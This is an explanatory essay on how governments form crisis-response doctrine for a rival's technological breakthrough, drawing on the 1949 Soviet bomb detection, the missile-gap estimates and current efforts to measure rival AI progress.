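# How states form crisis response doctrine for a rival's technological breakthrough

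## What a crisis response doctrine is and when a rival's advance becomes a crisis

A crisis response doctrine is a set of principles that people inside a government have agreed on for handling a certain kind of crisis. It covers what to do, who decides and in what order. Officials may have written it down, or it may exist only as habit. One such crisis begins when a rival state suddenly gains a powerful technology. The government facing that rival then has to confirm the advance, judge how much it matters, settle who will decide, and choose a response.

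Most of the evidence about how governments respond to a rival's advance comes from the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957 and placed nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. In 1983 the United States announced a ballistic missile defence programme, and Soviet leaders had to work out what it meant for them. Governments now face the same problem with advanced artificial intelligence, and are still working out what they would do if a rival pulled ahead.

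### Estimates, doctrine, plans and declarations

Suppose a government fears that its rival will build a quantum computer able to break the encryption that protects bank transfers and diplomatic cables. A quantum computer calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, and a large enough one could solve the mathematical problems on which much encryption rests. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, proposes that agencies prepare for this case now, since many people already think such a machine will eventually be built.

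The government's intelligence agencies would produce an intelligence estimate, a formal judgement of what the rival has or will have, and when. They might estimate that a working machine is three to six years away. Such estimates can understate or overstate a rival's progress. American agencies expected the first Soviet atomic bomb at least five years later than it came. In 2002 they judged that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but US forces found no such programmes after the invasion.

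The doctrine would apply whether the machine came in three years or in ten. It might consist of a few principles: the government should assume, from the day the agencies confirm a working machine, that the rival can read every message it has ever intercepted; it should protect military networks before commercial ones; and the head of government should decide whether to tell the public.

A contingency plan is narrower: it is a set of actions prepared for one foreseen event. Here it would list which networks must change their encryption, in what sequence, and which office gives the order. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) ties the term to hypothetical situations and to planning "outside of crisis conditions". Such plans vary a good deal in depth, so a government that has one may have prepared very little. At the lowest level in the Army War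 College's *Contingency Plans*, a commander's staff sketches several possible courses of action, and the product may be no more than a briefing or a memorandum. The next level up is a base plan, which sets out how the operation would run and the main forces it would need.

Declaratory policy is what a government publicly says it will do. Our imaginary government might announce that it would treat the use of a quantum computer against its banks as an armed attack, whatever its internal plans were. A real example is China's pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Beijing repeated it in a November 2025 policy paper, which is excerpted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Policies of NWSs* (2026).

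The importance of such statements is debatable. Ford (2010), in *The Obama Nuclear Review*, called declaratory policy the least substantive part of nuclear policy, symbolic compared with real planning and capability. An earlier dispute suggests that he understated its importance. In January 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would answer Soviet aggression at a time and place of its own choosing and with any of its weapons, a policy soon known as massive retaliation. Paul Nitze, who had run the State Department's planning staff under the previous president, thought the threat was not credible. He also complained, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, that the policy drew money and attention away from conventional forces. If he was right, a declaration that few people believed still affected what the United States could do in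 a crisis.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A government can respond with force through a preventive or a pre-emptive attack, terms that people often confuse. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. A government launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike. Bombing the laboratory while engineers are still assembling the quantum computer would be preventive. The bombing would be pre-emptive if the rival had massed its troops and seemed ready to use the machine that night to read the defenders' orders as they went out.

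The difference between preventive and pre-emptive attack matters for doctrine because each relies on different intelligence. A state considering preventive attack estimates what the rival will be able to do in some years' time, while one considering pre-emptive attack looks for evidence of what the rival intends to do in the next hours or days. A technological breakthrough mostly raises the question of preventive attack, because a new machine or weapon adds to a rival's strength well before anyone can show that the rival means to use it.

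In 1954, the columnist Joseph Alsop proposed a preventive war against the communist world. *America's Cold Warrior* reports that Nitze objected partly because neither the president, nor his National Security Council (the body in which the president and senior officials settle security policy), nor the public would support one. He also argued that a first strike would destroy at best 50 to 75 per cent of Soviet cities and might not destroy the Soviet bombers, which would then deliver at least 150 atomic weapons to targets in the United States.

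### Strategic technological surprise

Rivals make technical advances all the time, and few of these cause a crisis. Langan Riekhof and Lin's definition of strategic technological surprise helps identify the ones that might. They define it as a development in technology that significantly and unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain, and therefore requires a major response. The person surprised must be a decision maker responsible for policy in the area. Surprise among scientists alone does not count, and a development that scientists foresaw can still be a surprise if their warning never reached decision makers. A capability that the United States has had for years can also upset American planning when an adversary acquires it.

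On this definition, the effect of the quantum computer on a government depends on the encryption that government uses. If it still sends its secrets under the old encryption, the machine overturns an assumption behind almost everything it does. A government that replaced its encryption two years earlier has lost much less, though it still has to worry about old messages the rival recorded.

A new technology can surprise leaders at several stages of its development. The surprise may be that it exists at all, as it would have been if cold fusion had worked. According to the Hoover paper, this is rare, and early reports of a real breakthrough are hard to tell from error, while many well-publicised "breakthroughs" turn out to be hype. More often, leaders know that a technology is possible but misjudge when it will arrive, as happened with the Soviet bomb and would happen again if a code-breaking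 quantum computer arrived in the next couple of years.

A technology can also surprise through how it is used. Manufacturers designed small quadcopter drones for hobbyists and aerial photographers, but soldiers in Ukraine use them to spot for artillery and drop grenades. The speed at which a technology spreads can be another surprise. Electric light took almost 70 years after Edison's light bulb to reach most American households, whereas smartphones and large language models spread around the world before rules or habits could adjust. A technology's later effects may be slower still and larger, as with the printing press, which helped to overturn established powers long after Gutenberg. Langan Riekhof and Lin add the compound case, in which one technology has its full effect only when others arrive. The internet, for example, needed cheap personal computers, and later smartphones, before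 it could reach ordinary people.

They expect the greatest risks to come more from unplanned applications and long-run disruption than from failures to foresee a particular invention. That may well be true of technology in general, but it fits less well with a rival state's sudden advance, where the question facing a president or prime minister has tended to be whether the other side has the technology yet. An older typology from the CIA, the US foreign intelligence agency, is closer to that problem. It puts military-technological surprise under "sudden hostile action", next to surprise attacks and coups, as the deliberate act of a single opponent. The Hoover definition does not require an opponent. It has the merit of covering civilian technology, where much of the development now happens, but a doctrine for dealing with a rival also has to deal with the rival's intentions, and a framework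 in which "the actors matter less" gives little help with those.

### The leaders' part in making a crisis

Because the definition counts a surprise as strategic only when it warrants a major response, policymakers' reaction helps determine whether it was strategic. Langan Riekhof and Lin accept this and call the matter "a somewhat discretionary decision". The Soviet missiles in Cuba illustrate their point about context. American leaders were shocked by where the missiles had turned up and by what they took that to mean, not by the fact that the Soviet Union had them.

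The response that events warrant can differ from the one leaders actually make. Suppose the imaginary government hears that the quantum computer works and does nothing for a year. Judging by its reaction, no strategic surprise took place, which is absurd if the rival has spent the year reading its cables. The surprise was strategic from the start if we go by what the situation warranted, but then someone has to judge what was warranted, and officials will disagree about that. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake and respond on a grand scale to an advance that turns out to be worth little.

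States have some discretion over whether to treat a rival's advance as a crisis, so someone must have the power to declare one. A doctrine can name that person in advance and specify what evidence is enough. Without a doctrine, the decision tends to fall to whoever first takes the news seriously.

### Warned and still surprised

The political scientist Richard Betts spent much of his career arguing that better intelligence would not solve most of this problem. In *Surprise Attack*, he argues that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings they receive, and much less because intelligence services fail to give any. His cases from the middle of the twentieth century include Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars, and in them he finds repeated missed chances to react to unmistakable signs. On this view, a state can easily be warned and still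 be surprised, because being prepared depends on what leaders do after an agency warns them.

Langan Riekhof and Lin list several reasons, most of them ordinary, why a leader who has been warned might fail to act. The warning may come too early, describe something improbable, or arrive when the leader has more urgent problems. Some leaders ignore experts because the message does not suit their agenda. Langan Riekhof and Lin also think that inquiries after the event make matters worse when they focus on failures of warning, because policymakers can then blame the agencies without explaining why they had no plan.

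Signs that look unmistakable in hindsight may have been less clear at the time, though. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) returns to Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and draws a somewhat different lesson. Military planners sort warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones, which gives policymakers a false sense of security because they come to expect certainty before they must act. Betts's leaders disbelieve good evidence, so they need someone with the standing to argue with them. Copple's are waiting for clearer evidence that may never arrive, so their government needs to agree beforehand on how much uncertainty it will act under.

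Western agencies saw signs of a possible Russian attack on Ukraine from late 2021. They made their conclusions public and passed the intelligence to Kyiv, where many people struggled to accept it (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). US intelligence was right about the 2022 invasion but was surprised when Russian forces failed to win quickly. An intelligence service can therefore predict an event correctly and still misjudge how it will turn out. This is one reason why Ikani, in *Beyond the Binary*, places the success of a warning on a spectrum and scores its analytical, process and political aspects separately.

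Officials can believe a threat is serious without changing policy. In *Blinded By Bias* (2025), a study by HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, senior NATO officials recall finding Russia's pressure on Ukraine extremely concerning, but NATO did not change its posture. The matter was less urgent because Ukraine was not a member, and even for a member, a change would have needed a political decision by the alliance's council and the approval of 30 governments.

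### The working parts

Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, treats warning and response as a single process in which intelligence services warn of a threat to prompt an informed response and make it possible. For a rival's breakthrough, that process has six parts, which the example of the quantum computer can illustrate.

A response starts with detection, when analysts notice, for example, that the rival's leading physicists have stopped publishing, or that a secret has leaked that only a code-breaker could have read. They report the observation and how sure they are of it. The next step is to estimate the rival's capability and how fast it will grow. An estimate might be that the machine probably exists, can break one important key a week, and will be ten times faster within two years. The estimate then goes to whoever has authority. If nobody has settled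 who that is, it circulates among the defence ministry, the central bank and the intelligence services, each with a reason to think the problem belongs to it.

Once authority is settled, the person who holds it may choose a response within set limits. The government could build its own machine, speed up the change of encryption, sabotage the rival's laboratory, open talks, or accept the loss. The decision must then be communicated to the people who will carry it out, as well as to allies, the public and perhaps the rival. Langan Riekhof and Lin want the channels and trusted messengers in place beforehand, because people in a crisis do not know whom to believe.

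Rehearsal is last on the list, although it has to happen before the event. Officials practise with the actual orders, messages and telephone numbers from the communication part, then use the faults they find to correct every earlier part. An exercise might show that the estimate reaches the head of government two days late, or that no one at the central bank has heard of the plan.

A weakness early in the sequence is hard to correct later. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept US foreign intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing what they knew in time, so no one could put together the information the government already had.

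### Doctrine before the event and after it

A government can work through these parts in advance, or only once the rival's technology is already in operation. In the second case it improvises, and if the response seems to work, officials use it again next time, which is how habitual doctrine often begins.

The US armed forces are an example of the deliberate route. Their written doctrine is narrower than government-wide doctrine because it covers how forces from several services fight together, but the procedure for agreeing on it is public. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), the services, the combatant commands, the National Guard Bureau and the Joint Staff each vote on contentious points. A standard revision is scheduled to take 300 days. Changes have a 100-day process, and urgent changes have a separate one. A joint doctrine note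 can fill a gap temporarily, but it is neither authoritative nor approved. The manual also bases doctrine on existing capabilities and confines emerging practices and possible future challenges to separate chapters and appendices. This is sensible for a handbook on fighting, but it means that a rival's new technology will usually arrive before the doctrine for it.

Doctrine prepared in advance may be written for an event that never comes, a risk that improvised doctrine avoids. The usual answer is President Eisenhower's remark that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything." Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that people who have planned know their resources, their constraints and the points at which someone must decide, so they can quickly put together a new plan when the old one fails. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* dropped the separate terms "deliberate" and "crisis action"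 planning on the grounds that both use the same processes. If the steps are the same, a government that starts early mostly gains time to find out who disagrees, buy what the plan requires, and check whether anyone has the authority it assumes.

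## Detecting and confirming the breakthrough

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan, and did not announce it. American intelligence analysts had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test. The US government found out within weeks because the Air Force had started collecting airborne dust over the North Pacific, although hardly anyone then expected to find bomb debris in it.

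### From the explosion to the announcement

On Saturday 3 September, a WB-29 weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filter papers to trap dust. One paper, after three hours in the air at 18,000 feet, gave 85 counts a minute under a Geiger counter, above the alert threshold of 50. According to Northrup and Rock, whose insiders' account appeared in the CIA's internal journal, the Air Force had recently halved that threshold from 100, so this paper would not have raised an alert under the old rule. A second paper from the same plane gave 153.

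This was alert number 112. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111, according to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. At the Air Force's data centre, a chart left over from Friday's intelligence briefing still gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet test. The staff spent the Labor Day weekend sending out more planes and plotting how fast the radioactivity was fading. By 3:30 a.m. on Wednesday, 7 September, a laboratory had found fission products in the samples, according to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that produced American nuclear weapons. The fission products could have come from a bomb or a reactor accident.

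Two days later the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, circulated a cautious note, *Report of Surveilance* (1949), which listed four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium works at Hanford that had drifted out to sea and back, and waste or an explosion at a Soviet atomic plant. He pointed out that a volcano had been active in northern Japan on 2 September. But volcanoes do not produce fresh fission products, so the laboratory's findings had already ruled out that explanation.

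On the same day, the radioactive air crossed North America and headed out over the Atlantic. The Air Force wanted the British to sample it, but Britain's next routine sampling flight was not due until 14 September, and waiting even a day might lose the samples. Telling the British might break the Atomic Energy Act, and nobody had settled in advance who could decide whether to do it. Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, called the British representative at home at six in the evening.

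By that date, most of the people who knew about the samples believed that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, but Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, did not. His deputy for atomic energy, William Webster, told him that 95 per cent of the experts accepted the evidence, and Johnson chose to side with the other 5 per cent. The detection programme also nearly lost its funding that week. A study panel formed in the spring had recommended cutting the programme's budget below what it had already committed, and by 16 September a Pentagon research board had ordered it to stop spending. The board's chairman reversed the order because of what the programme was working on.

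On 8 September, Webster had foreseen that people would find the news hard to accept, since the Soviets were ahead of schedule and the evidence was indirect. So he proposed a review by scientists whom both the military and the Commission would trust. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, chaired it, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was a member. The panel met on 19 September, questioned the people who had collected and analysed the samples, and agreed unanimously that the findings were "consistent with" the explosion of an atomic bomb.

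President Truman was still unsure the next day. He also had other reasons to wait: Britain had just devalued the pound, strikes threatened at home and the UN General Assembly was meeting. The Commission wanted a prompt announcement because about 300 people knew and a leak seemed inevitable. Truman reviewed the evidence with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 21 September and made the news public on the 23rd. Northrup and Rock describe a meeting that day at which officials were considering waiting a few more days for further analysis, until a telephone caller warned that a rumour would be circulating within the hour. In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) referred to "an atomic explosion" and never to a bomb. Hewlett and Duncan think this wording may reflect his remaining doubts.

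The laboratory took four days to establish that fission had occurred. Ruling out an accident, persuading senior officials and deciding when to announce the finding took another sixteen days.

### How debris identifies a bomb

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it leaves lighter nuclei, many of them radioactive. Each kind decays at its own fixed rate, so a laboratory can work out when the fission took place. Barium-140, for example, loses half its atoms in about 13 days, and zirconium-95 in about 64. Thirteen days after an explosion, half of the barium and 87 per cent of the zirconium remain, so the ratio of barium to zirconium has dropped to about 57 per cent of its starting value. A chemist who knows the proportions in which fission produces the two can calculate the date of the explosion from that ratio.

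The age of fission products also helps to distinguish a bomb from a reactor. A reactor builds them up over weeks or months, so an accident would release a mixture of old and new material. In September 1949, American planes collected more than 500 radioactive samples across much of the northern hemisphere, and their matching ages and composition pointed to a single large reaction. Meteorologists traced the winds backwards and placed the reaction over the Asian land mass in the last days of August.

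The samples also contained neptunium-239, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons, so the Air Force concluded that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a uranium shell. Later the Naval Research Laboratory extracted plutonium from rainwater collected at Kodiak, Alaska, and its mix of isotopes matched an explosion better than a reactor accident. Analysts had at first found no trace of the blast in recordings of sound waves. When they checked again, they found weak signals at two stations and used them to locate the blast to within 100 miles and time it to within ten minutes.

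All this depended on practice during the United States' own weapons tests at Eniwetok, in the Pacific, in the spring of 1948, when the Air Force learned how to catch debris and what it looked like.

### Why the system already existed

The United States decided to look for foreign atomic explosions before anyone expected one soon. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting them anywhere in the world. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for the capability to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". Both could support detection without believing a Soviet bomb was close, as long as they expected one eventually and thought the government would want to know.

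Eisenhower's order came with no money and no priority. The Air Force asked for $30 million, which reviewers cut to $12 million and then to $6 million. A committee chaired by Oppenheimer restricted the research largely to collecting debris because it thought listening for explosions at long range was unpromising. That judgment was mostly right, since debris established that the Soviets had tested a bomb in 1949 and acoustic data only refined the finding afterwards. The planners had wanted a network that combined several methods, but by the spring of 1949 they had an interim version that relied mainly on weather planes, with filters added to flights the Air Force was already making.

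### Why the forecasts failed

As the CIA studied the Soviet bomb project, its projections became more precise but less accurate (Steury, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, 2005). In October 1946 its analysts expected a Soviet bomb at some time between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted it could come before 1953. Hillenkoetter's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) told the president that mid-1950 was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. The CIA issued the same dates again on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. On 20 September, the day after the Bush panel had reached its conclusion, the CIA repeated mid-1953 in a paper by analysts who had little contact with the scientific side of intelligence.

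The most probable date was therefore wrong by just under four years, though people sometimes quote five or more. Hillenkoetter told Congress in October that the error was only "a few months", which is roughly true when measured from the earliest possible date. An estimate that gives both dates is hard to prove wrong, but the earliest date is little help to a planner who remembers only the most probable one.

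The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had very little good ore, but the Soviets were already using poorer ore from the Urals. Analysts also assumed that Western export controls were keeping out the equipment the Soviets needed. They based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had spies in it and knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

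The CIA had evidence that should have made it question its view. From December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. Production reached 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Shipping papers showed the calcium going to a known Soviet uranium works. That much calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the estimated ore reserves could support. The analysts kept their estimate of the reserves and concluded that the Soviet programme must be going badly.

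They were also watching the wrong kind of reactor. A State Department cover note on the July 1949 estimate reported definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not make enough plutonium before mid-1951. The note added that there was not even a rumour of Soviet reactor-grade graphite, the alternative, though it could not rule out a graphite reactor. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* records that the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor. The cover note explained that these estimates were meant to err on the safe side by assuming the Soviets would solve their problems reasonably quickly.

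Analysts forecasting the date had to be right about ore, equipment, reactor design and Soviet skill, and they had no way to check any of these until the bomb went off. The Air Force only had to determine whether an explosion had happened. Wind carried the debris across the Soviet border, several laboratories could examine it separately, and the Soviet government did not know that anyone was collecting it. Good detection did not fully make up for the poor forecast, because people who trusted the forecast needed more evidence before they accepted the detection results.

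### How far a signal should move belief

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much more. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if there was a test ÷ chance of the signal if there was none)

Suppose analysts put the chance that the Soviet Union has tested a bomb in the past fortnight at 1 per cent. Their detector raises an alarm after 90 per cent of tests, but natural causes also set it off in 10 per cent of fortnights without a test. In 1,000 such fortnights, the alarm would go off in nine of the ten with a test and in 99 of the 990 without one. Only 9 of the 108 alarms would therefore follow a test, so one alarm raises the chance of a test from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. There has still probably been no test, but it is well worth sending more planes.

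A second, independent signal of the same quality multiplies the odds by nine again, to 9 to 11, or 45 per cent. The starting estimate matters a great deal here:

| Evidence | Analysts began at 1% | Analysts began at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 8% | 50% |
| Two independent alarms | 45% | 90% |
| Three independent alarms | 88% | 99% |

With these numbers, a government that was too confident in its forecast needs roughly one extra signal. A better test can make up for the lack of that signal. If radiochemical analysis gives a false positive only 1 per cent of the time and detects 90 per cent of real tests, adding it to a single alarm raises the 1 per cent group's estimate from 8 to 89 per cent.

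The real system of 1949 produced about two false alarms a week, many more than the invented one, so alert 112 alone was very weak evidence. The second filter paper was stronger evidence but not independent of the first, because both came from the same aircraft. Some of the planes had picked up contamination at Eniwetok and had caused false alerts before, and a contaminated plane would have spoiled both papers. The British flights, the rainwater and the separate analysis at Los Alamos added much more evidence, because one faulty plane or laboratory could not explain them all.

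When a working detector records nothing, a test is less likely to have taken place. After Truman's announcement, the Soviet government tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. American officials replied that their instruments would almost certainly have picked up an earlier explosion (Grey River Argus, *HOW LONG HAS SOVIET HAD ATOM BOMB?*, 1949). With the detector in the example, two weeks without a detection divide the odds of a test by nine. This reasoning applies only to periods when the detector was running, and the American network did not begin routine operation until the spring of 1949.

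### What could play the part of the air filter for AI

Training an AI model releases no debris for other countries to collect, as a nuclear test can. The easiest way for a government to find out how far a rival has got is to examine the models that the rival's companies choose to publish. This works quite well for China at present. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then download the model and test it.

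The US government tests rivals' AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July it worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which measured how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. On 41 tasks involving the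 JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

These figures have limits that a radiation count does not. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the testers could run only some of their evaluations because of how they had to host the model, and that the overall score rested on a single benchmark. Results also go out of date quickly. The British institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 8 December 2026) compared Moonshot's October model with an American one from June on three simulated computer networks and found that they performed about equally. In July the institute had estimated that models with published weights were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattack, and it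 thinks the gap has broadly held.

Observers measure the AI gap between the US and China in different ways. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes a lag of up to nine months. Both could be true, because when most models score near the top of a test, a few points can represent many months of work. Governments that wanted to treat a lead of a certain size as a crisis would first have to agree on what to measure.

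A more serious problem is that published models show only what a developer has decided to release. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos paper, warns that a lack of public announcements should not reassure governments, because a state would try to hide any breakthrough that gave it a strategic advantage. Suppose a government puts the chance of a Chinese breakthrough at 10 per cent, and thinks that China would conceal one four times out of five. Hearing no announcement would then lower the estimate only to about 8 per cent. In the bomb detector example, a quiet fortnight would have lowered it to about 1 per cent.

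Suppose that a rival's leading AI company starts using its own unreleased models for research, and that this doubles how fast it improves them. The company's staff could see the change in their internal test results. Outsiders who tested only the released models would see the effect later, and would have to guess whether it came from AI helping with the research, more computing power or a better training method. The company's public statements would help only if it chose to report the change accurately. An independent evaluator with access to internal data might be able to measure the change, but a foreign government would not get that data.

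Computing and energy use are harder to hide. Satellites can photograph a large data centre under construction, and analysts can roughly estimate its capacity from its power supply and cooling equipment. The images do not show whether the machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a developer can rent computing power in another country. Like the uranium estimates of the 1940s, these estimates of progress are based on the supply of an ingredient. An analyst who assumes that export controls on chips are holding China back, and that Chinese engineers need as many chips as American ones, could make nearly the same mistake as the CIA.

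Espionage could obtain what the other methods cannot, such as internal test results, research plans or the weights of an unreleased model. Stolen weights would be the best evidence, because a government could run the model itself. A single agent's report is weaker, because the agent may misunderstand the work or pass on what the rival wants others to believe. Analysts may also discount a good report that conflicts with figures they trust more, as they did with the calcium from Bitterfeld. A government could guard against this by deciding beforehand which combination of reports, data-centre estimates and model tests would count as confirmation, and by checking that they did not all depend on the same assumption.

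## Estimating what the breakthrough is worth

After confirming a rival's breakthrough, a government has to judge how much it matters by estimating how much of the new technology the rival will have, how soon, and what the rival could do with it. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The announcement was true, and American agencies quickly accepted it, but they then spent four years overestimating how many of these missiles the Soviet Union was putting into service. In August 1960 the CIA expected 150 to be ready on launchers by mid-1961, but the actual number was four. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap.

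### The missile estimates, 1957 to 1961

The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957) projected that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype missiles at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. In August 1958 the agencies moved the date for the first ten to 1959 and for the 500 to 1961 or 1962. A footnote in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* explains that the analysts chose the figures 100 and 500 arbitrarily, to give some measure of how fast the Soviet Union could build and deploy missiles. A reader who missed the footnote could easily mistake these figures for a forecast of how many it would have. The analysts had no direct evidence that it was preparing to produce or deploy any.

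The small number of Soviet test flights was the first sign that something was wrong. By August 1958 the CIA had counted six. Thomas Lanphier, an Air Force veteran who worked for the company building the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that there must have been more. His company had found that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, and the Soviet Union was supposedly about to deploy 100. Investigators searched for more tests and found none. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the search in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode. The contradiction Lanphier had spotted was real, but it could equally mean that the forecast was wrong, and the CIA took many months to accept that.

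In August 1959 Dulles consulted a panel of missile experts from industry and the armed forces. They had expected 30 to 40 tests by then, and there had been 25. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), reports that the panel concluded the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, not as a crash effort.

In February, the agencies accepted this in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). They now forecast missiles on launchers, since a missile in storage can't be fired. They also began to disagree about the numbers. By August, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they had abandoned a common forecast and were choosing between three illustrative programmes. Dulles preferred the one that reached 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force chose 700, and the Army and Navy chose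 200.

The table shows how the forecasts changed. The mid-1961 figures in the second row come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The last row gives the numbers that Parkinson and Potter took from analysis of the whole programme later in the 1960s.

| Estimate | 1961: main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Mid-1963: main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
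|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 | 350–450 | 640 | low end of range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | same as main | 75–125 | about 250 | same as main |
| Later count | 4 | | | 91 | | |

### Where the high figures came from

Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake about bombers. In the mid-1950s Air Force intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have about 500 bombers able to reach the United States. It assumed that the Moscow factory worked two shifts and built the planes in batches of ten, and that a second factory would soon be building them too. CIA economists looked at photographs of the planes and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19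 or 25 to 29, which suggested batches of five. The bomber forecast collapsed in 1957, just as the Soviet Union tested its missile. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence then changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500, because it had always based the number on what the Soviets would need to destroy their American targets.

In 1960 analysts were still estimating how many missiles the Soviets would build from how many they would need, and the answer depended heavily on how reliable the missiles were assumed to be. The main targets were the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force. In 1957 the agencies expected only about half of Soviet missiles to work. Suppose an attacker wants to destroy 100 bases and every working missile hits. At that rate, one missile per base leaves about 50 bases standing, three leave 12 or 13, and six leave one or two, so the attacker needs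 some 600 missiles to destroy nearly all of them. If four missiles in five work, 300 are enough. In February 1960 the agencies calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers would be very likely to do severe damage to the bases in mid-1961. By August they admitted that their results varied too much to be a reliable guide to Soviet plans.

The agencies also disagreed about what the Soviet leaders wanted. Most thought the aim was a force big enough to deter an attack, or to strike first if one seemed imminent. They argued that even with 400 to 500 missiles, the Soviet Union would face retaliation from bombers already in the air and from submarines and carriers at sea, so its planners would not see this as "decisive military superiority". The Air Force's intelligence chief thought the Soviet leaders did want decisive superiority, and forecast 880 launchers by mid-1964.

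All the agencies' high figures depended on the belief that the Soviet Union would widely deploy the missile it kept testing, which Americans called the SS-6. The missile was reliable but enormous, needed elaborate support facilities, and could not be kept fuelled for long. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and to develop a smaller missile instead. But in February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June presented the claim as fact.

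### How satellite photographs settled the matter

By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 places where the Soviet Union might be deploying ICBMs. It confirmed one, the test range, and rated four of the others as possible and none as probable. The Air Force thought the search was missing the evidence. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that the agencies were overestimating Soviet strength because they dismissed this evidence as insufficient.

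How much a failed search should count depends on how much of the ground the searchers have seen. Suppose the Soviet Union had 150 launchers in complexes of eight, or about 19 complexes, scattered at random. If cameras had covered a tenth of the likely territory, they would have a 14 per cent chance of missing every complex. If they had covered half, that chance would be about one in half a million, but a single complex would still escape half the time. Partial coverage can therefore rule out a large force long before a small one. In early 1960 American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the Air Force had some grounds for doubting the failed search, but it had much less reason to raise its own forecast that summer.

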